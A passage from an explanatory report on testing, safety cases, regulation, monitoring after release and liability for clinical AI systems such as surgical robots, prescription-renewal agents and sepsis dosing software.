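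*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that nobody can be confident they have found all the significant risks without a systematic method such as STPA. But even a systematic method finds only the hazards that the team can imagine, and it doesn't measure how often they will occur. The ratings of MammoBot's hazards, from "annoyance" to "high", describe only severity. The analysis also covers the design rather than the finished robot, so it may miss hazards if the two differ.

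### Simulated operating rooms

Simulation lets developers see the effects of the system's own actions without endangering anyone. In November 2026 Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, presented his work on testing robots in digital copies of operating rooms. *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (Health Data Management, 2026) describes how the researchers build a copy from recordings of a real room, then generate the view that a robot's cameras would have from any position.

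In Unberath's example, a humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other objects left after a procedure. The researchers tried variations of the task in software, selected one version of the program, and ran it on a real robot in a mock operating room. The robot used its own sensors to perceive the scene and plan its actions.

Unberath contrasted robots that choose their next move with machines that carry out a fixed plan, such as some used in eye surgery and orthopaedics. Much of the evidence for the fixed-plan machines concerns their precision and repeatability. Robots that choose their moves also have to cope with different rooms, lighting and obstructions, and simulation makes it practical to test them in many combinations of these conditions.

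A digital copy never matches the room exactly. *TwinOR* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, measured the differences. The room's surfaces were off by 14 to 23 millimetres on average, people's joints by 3.5 centimetres, and large equipment such as the operating table by 9 centimetres. A simulated humanoid that followed a 27-metre path around the table could locate itself to within about 12 centimetres.

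Errors of that size hardly matter to a robot that crosses the room with half a metre to spare, but they would matter if it had to reach past a sterile tray. The copies also leave out small instruments and soft tissue, so they can't show what happens when a tool touches a patient. Unberath also presented part of a gallbladder operation that he said a robot had performed on a live pig. Animal experiments can reveal problems with breathing and bleeding that the copies don't include.

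Running more simulations won't reveal failures caused by conditions the simulation leaves out. Suppose 1 in 100 real operating rooms has a wet floor, the simulation has none, and the robot slips whenever the floor is wet. A million simulated runs will show none of these slips, but they will happen in 1% of real rooms.

### Silent trials

A silent trial runs the system on live patient data but hides its output from the people giving care. It can reveal distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the model and the data it receives in use.

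*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on held-back images from the original data. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUC dropped to 0.50, no better than chance. It flagged every kidney, including all 387 that turned out not to need surgery.

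The researchers first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and the side of the affected kidney differed. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. An updated model reached 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial. The failure harmed no infants, because the clinical team never saw the predictions.

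A silent trial shows an acting system's choice at each moment but, like old records, can't show what would have followed from it, because the patient gets the doctor's treatment. It also can't show whether a doctor would have corrected a bad order or signed it. *AI as an intervention*, which argues for judging clinical AI by patients' outcomes, suggests that silent trials measure something closely related to the outcome that matters.

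*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the output against what was wrong with the patient. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), though a project called CANAIRI is developing some.

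### Supervised use on a few patients

In the next stage, the system affects a small number of patients while someone stands ready to intervene. In the AMIE study, one of seven specially trained doctors watched each chat live by screen sharing. Under criteria set in advance, the doctor had to stop the chat if the patient was in danger, became seriously distressed by it, might come to clinical harm or asked to end it. Across 100 completed conversations, the doctors never stopped one.

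This result shows that real patients can use AMIE under close supervision. AMIE may still have made mistakes, but the doctor talked to each patient immediately afterwards and corrected any errors. Without that conversation, some patients might have gone home with wrong information. The patients also saw their own clinician within five days, and the study had no comparison group.

### What a run of successes can prove

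If a system fails with probability p in each case, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger numbers of cases, p is approximately 3/n.

| Cases without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
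| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SRT-H's eight successful gallbladder tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. AMIE's 100 conversations are compatible with a safety stop in up to 3% of chats. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

Even a good system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases.

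The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will handle later. Three thousand operations by one surgeon in one hospital are weak evidence about other hospitals, and ten prescriptions for the same patient are not ten independent cases. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers notice only half, 3,000 cases with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above 2 in 1,000. The developers also have to decide in advance how many cases to run and what counts as a failure. Otherwise they could stop after a lucky streak or explain away a bad result.

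Finally, the system has to stay the same while cases accumulate. Strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count, because the earlier cases tested a different version. A hospital that uses the system on ten patients a day needs 300 days to reach 3,000 cases. If the developer updates the system monthly, each version gets about 300 cases, which can only rule out failure rates above 1%.

Developers can keep using some of the earlier evidence if they run old cases through both the old and new versions. If the output differs in only 30 of 3,000 cases, experts can examine those 30 closely. For a system that acts, this comparison can't show what the new actions would have led to. Changes outside the software can also invalidate the count, as a change in file format did for the Toronto team.

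### Randomized trials and wider authority

A randomized trial can show whether patients do better with the system than with ordinary care, taking into account how staff respond to it. Such trials are rare for medical AI. HealthDay (2026) reports a study by Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 2.5% had links to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

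*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reports positive main results in 70 of 86 trials. But these trials concentrated on software that interprets medical images, so they provide little evidence about systems that act.

Even a large trial can miss rare harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious complications from 1% to 2%, a trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it needs about 23,500 in each group. A trial also tests a particular version of the system in particular hospitals, so its protocol should specify how the researchers will handle updates.

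Developers can then widen the system's authority in steps. Utah is trying this with Doctronic's agent, although the plan the state describes has no randomized comparison. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, the renewal goes out first and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, clinicians check only random samples. The first phase covers 250 patients and the second the next 1,000, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. On the action scale, the agent moves from A2 to A3 between phases one and two.

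Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, all in phase one. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The state has started an independent review. If phase two followed the same pattern for 1,000 patients with one request each, about 65 of the 720 renewals would go to a pharmacy even though a doctor would have disagreed.

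Most of those disagreements might be harmless. In a spring 2026 update on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says none of the disagreements reported so far carried more than a minor-to-moderate risk and nobody had reported a serious incident. But 250 patients are too few to rule out a 1% rate of serious harm, even if none of them is seriously harmed.

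In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The phases are poorly suited to detecting this harm, because a renewal can look correct on the day even if a better treatment exists. The state replied that the agent assesses the patient each time, that patients must also see a doctor regularly, and that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. It did not suspend the pilot. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

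Wider use can reveal rarer failures because there are more cases, but staff notice fewer of those failures when they review less. If clinicians check a random 5% of renewals, they will have reviewed about 3,000 after 60,000 renewals.

### How a safety case works

No single stage of testing establishes that a system is safe, so someone has to explain how the results fit together. A safety case does this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

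In a case for the agent that orders potassium, for instance, a hospital might claim that the agent will cause a dangerous overdose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders for adults on general wards. Its evidence might include 3,000 supervised orders without an overdose and tests showing that the EHR rejects doses above a maximum. In its argument, the hospital has to explain why this evidence supports the claim, for example why the supervised patients resemble future ones. It should also list defeaters, which are reasons the claim could be wrong. For example, a second agent could order potassium for the same patient, so that two permitted doses add up to an overdose.

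*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the evidence used in safety cases. The types include test results, comparisons with other systems, risk calculations, explanations of how a model works internally, and expert judgement where test results are incomplete.

### The safety case for the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to the AI Clinician, the reinforcement learning system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. Experts defined four hazards that represent too much or too little of each treatment. The table shows how often doctors made each hazardous decision when a patient was in the relevant condition. Blood pressure is the mean pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart,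 roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Doctors took it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95 mmHg | The highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure of 55 mmHg or less and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Blood pressure of 75 mmHg or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high central venous pressure | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37.4% |

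The safety claim is that the AI Clinician avoids these decisions at least as well as doctors do. Festor and colleagues argue that the four hazards cover obvious overdoses and underdoses of both treatments. As evidence, they compared the software's choices with doctors' choices at 984,269 points in old intensive care records. The original AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often in three of the four situations, and the difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant.

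The team then retrained the software with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions, and the original software would have made 20,079. The retrained version would have made 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors.

This is useful evidence because the team turned a vague worry about bad doses into testable requirements and used its findings to change the design. But the improvement is modest, and several defeaters remain.

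Some decisions that the study counts as hazardous were probably deliberate. Doctors may leave low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient, or keep it high after certain kinds of bleeding in the brain. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had ended but acknowledge that some remained. Including these patients makes the doctors look less safe than they were, and the software also learned from these patients' records.

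The counts for the retrained version come from its training data, so it may do worse on new patients. The underlying records are also old, covering 2001 to 2012 in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*.

Another weakness, common to all stored data, is that the software always started from states that the doctors' treatment had produced. For example, a patient's 10 litres of accumulated fluid resulted from earlier decisions. Software that gave less fluid from the start might rarely lead to this hazard, but it could create others that the four tests would not detect, such as poor blood flow to the kidneys.

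Festor and colleagues call the approach necessary but not sufficient. They did not test the software in use or study how doctors would respond to it, so their work supports part of a safety case but not a decision to let the AI Clinician set doses. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

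### More recent safety cases

Hospitals have begun to base safety cases on silent trials. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial at an English hospital trust, which ran the software without showing radiologists the results. The findings went into a safety case under DCB0160, a National Health Service standard for organizations that introduce health software. This software only identifies abnormalities, so the safety case did not have to cover actions taken by the software itself.

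The published work on MammoBot, a system that does act, is a hazard analysis that links each hazard to a requirement, such as keeping the patient's posture within 5 millimetres. A complete safety case would also need evidence that the finished robot meets these requirements with real patients.

A numerical safety claim can be hard to support, as an example from outside medicine shows. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, even if it is updated during that time. Establishing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 three-month deployments without harm, so the case has to rely on controls around the agent and on how the company handles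 updates. The example is meant to show only that a case could be made once the controls and evidence exist, not that the agent is ready for use.

### Limits, stops and safe fallback states

Adding separate safety controls to a system can support a much stronger safety claim than testing the system alone. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous movement in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, and a separate emergency stop misses fewer than 1 in 100 of them. If the two fail independently, harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions. Showing this directly would take about 300,000 sessions without harm. Testing the parts separately takes about 3,000 sessions with the robot and 300 trials of the stop. Engineers can run the stop trials in a laboratory by commanding dangerous movements.

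If a faulty force sensor causes one in ten dangerous movements and also disables the stop, the rate of harm rises to about 1 in 9,000. The safety case should therefore include evidence that the stop has its own sensor, power supply and wiring.

MammoBot's software blocks each step until certain conditions are met. The patient or radiographer can also halt the arms by voice or from a control panel, and a separate hardware stop disables the motors. Each control needs its own test. The voice command, for example, won't work if the microphone can't pick up a frightened patient's voice.

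MammoBot supports people who can't hold themselves up, so it can't simply switch off. A patient could fall if its arms went limp or be trapped if they locked. When a session ends normally, the arms become less rigid but keep supporting her for a few seconds until staff take over. In an emergency, staff would need to reach her just as quickly, although they keep away from her during the X-ray. A safety case should give evidence of how long the robot can support a patient after a fault and how long staff take to reach her.

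Training a system to avoid an action does not guarantee that it will. The penalty used to train the AI Clinician reduced its hazardous choices, but 18,929 remained. A separate program that refuses the highest vasopressor dose when blood pressure is above 95 mmHg would stop all choices of that kind, if the blood pressure reading is right. A rule for untreated low blood pressure is harder to write, because requiring treatment does not determine which treatment to give. The safest fallback there is probably to call a doctor. Doctors also need a way to override the dose limit when an unusual patient requires it.

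### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A common objection is that developers can write a persuasive document without making the system any safer. They choose the evidence, and a busy hospital committee may not read 200 pages closely enough to notice what is missing.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe to operate. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the danger, and that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

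The objection is a good reason to distrust a case that developers write after finishing the design, but it is weaker against a case that can change the design or stop the project. The Toronto team set a target for its kidney model, found in the silent trial that the model was useless on new images, and fixed it before clinicians saw any predictions. A hospital can ask whether any test in the case could have gone badly enough to delay the system, and how the developers responded to any that did.

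The case also has to change with the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes it as a document that lasts from the start of development until the system is retired. Someone should therefore check after each update which evidence still applies. Such checks may be rare in practice, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models.

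Someone outside the development team should look for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and have the power to reject it. In Utah, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members signed the letter asking for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended, but the board is only advisory. The office that approved the pilot decides whether to change or cancel it, and may find it harder than an outsider would to conclude that the pilot has failed.

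## Regulation, monitoring in use, and liability

A regulator can keep an unsafe system off the market, but generally only if the law counts it as a medical device. Whether it does depends mainly on the product's intended use, meaning the purpose its manufacturer gives in labels, instructions and advertising. For example, a motion sensor sold to switch on the hall light becomes a medical device if the company sells it to detect early signs of a urinary infection.

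### A reminder, an alert and a pump

The FDA often does not enforce its device rules on software for wellness or self-management, such as medication reminders, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. It would probably take the same approach to an app that reminds an older woman every evening to put her walking frame beside the bed. The maker would have a much weaker case for avoiding enforcement if the app analysed her gait and told her that she was likely to fall that night and should stay in bed. The FDA regards software as a device when it gives patients or caregivers recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.

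For software used by health professionals, US law makes an exception. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
- It works with medical information, such as test results, diagnoses and guidelines.
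- It supports a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- The professional can check the basis of a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A sepsis alert usually fails the last condition because the FDA assumes that nobody has time to check the software's reasoning during a critical, time-sensitive task. The agency also notes that time pressure makes automation bias worse. In 2022 it first named a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. At that time, the EHR companies Epic and Cerner had sepsis tools in use without FDA clearance, MedTech Dive reported.

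The agent that handles potassium orders could be a medical device or exempt, depending on its permissions. A potassium result in the EHR counts as medical information, so an agent that lists several options for the doctor could be exempt. If the agent drafts a single order, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. An agent that places the order itself is a device because it replaces the doctor's judgement.

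A product's legal status does not always follow its action level, though. The FDA counts any image as medical once software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if somebody recorded it for another reason. A product like TRACER, which answers questions about video of intensive care patients, would therefore fail the first condition even though it only informs people.

An automatic insulin pump is a medical device because it measures the body and delivers a drug. Software that only interpreted the pump's sensor readings for a doctor would also be a device, because the FDA treats continuous glucose readings as a pattern, though it treats a single result as medical information.

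### How the FDA handles closed loops and planned updates

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). The first automated insulin system, in 2016, had to go through premarket approval, the most demanding route. Since 2019 the FDA has put insulin controllers in class II, with special requirements, if they work with separately sold pumps and sensors. Their manufacturers can use the 510(k) route, which requires showing that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Most of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices authorized so far took this route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

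In 2023 the FDA published guidance on closed-loop devices in general. It recommends that manufacturers analyse what happens when a sensor is wrong or late, build in a safe fallback mode, and make clear to users whether the machine or a person is in control.

An update that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new FDA review. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review a set of changes in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. The first such plans appeared in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

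A plan for a sepsis alert might let the manufacturer release a version retrained on newer records only if it finds at least 80% of the cases in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the old version. This kind of test works less well for a controller, because a fixed test set can't show the effects of the new doses it would give. A plan also has to stay within the approved purpose, so a manufacturer could not use one to turn an agent that drafts orders into one that places them.

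### The FDA's questions about generative AI

These rules suit software with a limited range of outputs. A language model can receive almost any question and word its answer in countless ways, so the FDA concedes that testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical (quoted in RAPS's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Framework for Regulating GenAI Devices*). In August 2026 the agency therefore published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and does not change any rules.

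The FDA's discussion paper proposes rating each function on two scales: how far the software directs or takes an action, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, lists some of the FDA's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy rates low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital rates high, even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding advice such as "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating.

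The second scale accounts for how much harm an agent could do, which the action levels A0 to A3 leave out. An agent that orders potassium by itself and one that orders a routine eye test by itself are both A3, but the first can do far more harm.

Manufacturers would test the finished product as well as the language model inside it. For agents, the proposed tests check whether the software detects when a tool has failed and whether it stops for human input before an irreversible step. Evidence from real care would follow, ranging from past cases and silent trials to prospective studies. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three device classes.

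The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should handle changes it did not make. If a device runs on another company's language model, that company may update the model without warning. Contracts can require notice, and the manufacturer could rerun a standard test every night to detect unannounced changes.

There is little precedent so far. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a narrow, clinician-supervised product from Updoc, one of the companies in the ADVOCATE programme. The Congressional Research Service, however, found no sign that the FDA had authorized any generative AI device. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

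Sixteen Stanford scholars, including Nigam Shah and the law professor Michelle Mello, sent the FDA policy recommendations on the closing date, according to Stanford HAI. Three of them had worked on an earlier reply about chatbots used as therapists, *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which called for benchmarks built with clinicians, mandatory reporting of test results and safety protocols, and a trusted outside evaluator. Such an evaluator would be at least as useful for agents that place orders, because their makers otherwise choose most of the evidence.

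The most important idea in the FDA's paper is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release tests only one version of the software and can bankrupt a small company. How safe this approach is depends on how quickly monitoring would reveal harm.

### Two laws for one device in the EU

In the EU, an AI-enabled device has to comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least class IIa. Closed-loop treatment devices are in class III, so an insulin controller can be a moderate-risk device in the US and a high-risk one in Europe. An independent organization called a notified body has to assess any device above class I.

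AI devices that need that assessment also fall under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices and IVDs Confirmed as High-Risk* explains that a political agreement in May 2026 settled a long dispute by confirming that these rules apply to medical devices. A sepsis alert based on machine learning would normally be covered, but a class I reminder app would not. A pump that follows a fixed PID formula is probably outside the AI Act, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, not simple rules written by people. The pump would still be in the highest class under device law.

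The Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. The systems must also record events automatically. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

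These duties address the problem that nurses described in the AI Now Institute's focus groups, which was that nobody seemed able to overrule a tool. But the duties don't set a staffing level, so a nurse could have the authority to stop a pump and still be too busy to do it.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the duties to that date, and to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Some medical devices may also fall under Annex III, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus” on AI* notes, so the maker of an emergency triage tool should plan for the earlier date. Devices already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

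The rules could still change before then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission can now limit AI Act duties where device law contains equivalent requirements. A separate proposal from the Commission's health department would remove medical devices from the high-risk rules entirely. That proposal was still under negotiation in spring 2026, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*.

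### The UK's commission on AI in healthcare

Device rules in Great Britain are still based on older EU law, which lets manufacturers place much software in the lowest class and certify it themselves. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), plans to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to monitor their devices in use more actively and, in most cases, report serious incidents within 15 days, down from 30.

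In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston. From December 2025 to February 2026, the commission sought evidence on whether current rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as software changes, and how to divide responsibility between companies, hospitals and clinicians. The MHRA aimed to publish a new framework in 2026 based on the commission's advice. It also runs the AI Airlock, in which it works with companies to solve regulatory problems with real products. It chose seven technologies for the second round in 2025.

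### What to track after release

The US Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) recommends monitoring a model's statistical performance, patients' outcomes and whether clinicians use the tool as intended. Tracking the model's inputs and actions also helps, because problems show up there sooner.

| Signal | Possible sign of trouble | How soon it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A laboratory changes its units, or images arrive in a new format | Minutes to days |
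| Outputs | Alerts double, or a pump gives 20% more insulin | Hours to days |
| Staff responses | Doctors reject more drafts, or sign nearly all of them within seconds | Days to weeks |
| Accuracy | A larger share of alerts is wrong | Weeks to months |
| Patient outcomes | More unexpected transfers to intensive care, or more deaths | Months |

An input check on the first new image would have found the change in file format that ruined the Toronto kidney model.

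A control chart helps staff distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose doctors normally reject 10% of an agent's drafts, and the agent writes 400 drafts a week. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the normal rate:

Limits = 0.10 ± 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.10 ± 0.045

Staff investigate if the weekly rate goes above 14.5% or below 5.5%. A low rate could mean that the agent has improved or that doctors have stopped reading the drafts. The rate crosses one of these limits by chance about once in seven years, so a hospital that monitors 20 rates this way would get about three false alarms a year.

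The chart is slow to detect small changes. If the true rejection rate rises to 13%, only about one week in six will cross the limit. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 11.5)

Here xₜ is the week's rejection rate in per cent, and 11.5 is halfway between the normal 10% and the 13% that staff want to detect. At a steady 13%, the sum grows by 1.5 a week and passes a threshold of 4 in the third week. Neither chart can show whether the software, the patients or the doctors have changed, so someone still has to investigate the cause.

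### Why the right answers arrive late

Accuracy is harder to track than rejections because it requires labels, which are the correct answers used to judge the system. For an agent that adjusts heart failure medicines, a sensible label is whether the patient dies or returns to hospital within 90 days. If an update on 1 January makes the agent worse, the first patients' results will not be complete until April. At 50 patients a day, the agent will have treated about 4,500 people by then.

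The FDA's idea of relying more on monitoring is reasonable for software whose mistakes show up quickly and can be reversed, such as an agent that books appointments. The main difficulty is that when harm is delayed or permanent, monitoring may detect it only after many patients have suffered it.

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, describes a way to monitor clinical AI without waiting for labels. The system checks a commercial program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Five other models, each with a different design, analyze the same scan, and the share that agree with the program indicates how far to trust its answer. The method doesn't need access to the program's inner workings, which companies usually keep secret.

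The team tested it on nearly 3,000 scans. When the program reported a bleed, warnings of low agreement improved accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were, but when it reported no bleed, the warnings helped only where bleeds were fairly common.

Suppose, for example, that the program misses 10% of bleeds and wrongly reports a bleed in 5% of healthy scans. The monitor flags half of the missed bleeds and 5% of the correct "no bleed" results. If 300 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, radiologists recheck about 48 negative scans and find 15 missed bleeds. If only 20 patients have a bleed, radiologists still recheck about 48 scans but find only one missed bleed.

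The five models also make mistakes on scans that are hard for radiologists, such as those with very faint bleeds, so they may agree with the program when it is wrong. Performance also varied by patients' sex, age and race. Each new task needs its own labelled training data, so the method still requires labelling, but at an earlier stage.

For a system that acts, agreement about a finding is only part of what matters. Five models could classify a patient's blood pressure as low and still provide no check on the dose that follows. A hospital could run several controllers silently and track how often their doses differ, but the brief includes no test of this.

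Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor their products as a condition of deployment, with a professional body such as the American College of Radiology checking the monitoring through accreditation. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has also asked the FDA for risk-based monitoring standards for vendors. Hospitals have an interest in moving this work to vendors, but some, especially small ones, may have no one who can do it.

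### What incident databases miss

Regulators may never learn of harm when it occurs. US hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but patients at home and their relatives report only if they choose to. Software that the law doesn't count as a device is outside this reporting system.

The people involved also have to suspect the software. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, points out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but hospital AI is largely invisible to them. A missed alert is especially hard to report because nothing visible happens. If a sepsis model fails to raise an alert and the patient dies, the death looks like the result of sepsis alone.

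The reports on the TruDi navigation system show the opposite problem, since nobody can tell how many of the reported injuries the software caused. A database of such reports can help identify possible harms, but it isn't enough on its own to calculate how often they occur.

### Who is liable when a supervised machine harms a patient

Suppose a manufacturer launches an automatic norepinephrine pump in the EU in January 2027. Its instructions allow one nurse to supervise two patients on the pump. In February the manufacturer sends out an update that mistakenly removes a check that held the dose steady when the blood pressure reading dropped suddenly. In March a sensor slips and reads too low. The pump raises the dose, the patient's blood pressure rises sharply, and a vessel in the brain bursts. The nurse, who has been assigned four patients, hears the alarm while helping another patient to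 breathe and arrives too late.

A claim against the nurse would normally require proof that she was negligent, meaning that she did not act as a reasonably competent nurse would have in her position. Staying with a patient who couldn't breathe was probably reasonable, but silencing the alarm without looking probably would not have been. Being named as the supervisor does not in itself make her negligent, though it may make her the obvious person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system they barely control.

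The hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, and here it may have been negligent itself, because it gave the nurse twice as many patients as the instructions allowed. From August 2028 a patient could also cite the AI Act's oversight duties, if the pump's software counts as AI. Courts decide these claims under national law, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025.

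The manufacturer faces a stricter rule under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, including AI. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court could well decide that a pump without the check was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that the pump was safe when it left the factory, because the company still controlled the updates.

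The nurse's late arrival would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, even if she had been negligent. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital. In any system where a person is supposed to catch errors, the manufacturer can't avoid paying for a defect by blaming that person.

Proving the defect would depend on the pump's logs. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. The hospital should therefore save the logs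 on the day of the injury.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the hospital had started using the pump in 2025, the 1985 directive would generally apply. The patient could still sue over the pump, but under the old rules a court assesses whether a product was defective when it went into circulation, which makes a claim over a faulty later update harder to pursue. An update that substantially modifies the pump could bring it under the new rules.

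In the United States, the outcome could depend on how the pump reached the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a manufacturer, whereas 510(k) clearance generally does not. A patient harmed by a pump with premarket approval might therefore have a realistic claim only against the hospital and its staff.

States can also relax their own rules for a company. Stanford HAI's *Healthcare AI Policy* notes that Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions, as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections. The agreement limits state enforcement but does not in itself settle whether an injured patient can sue.
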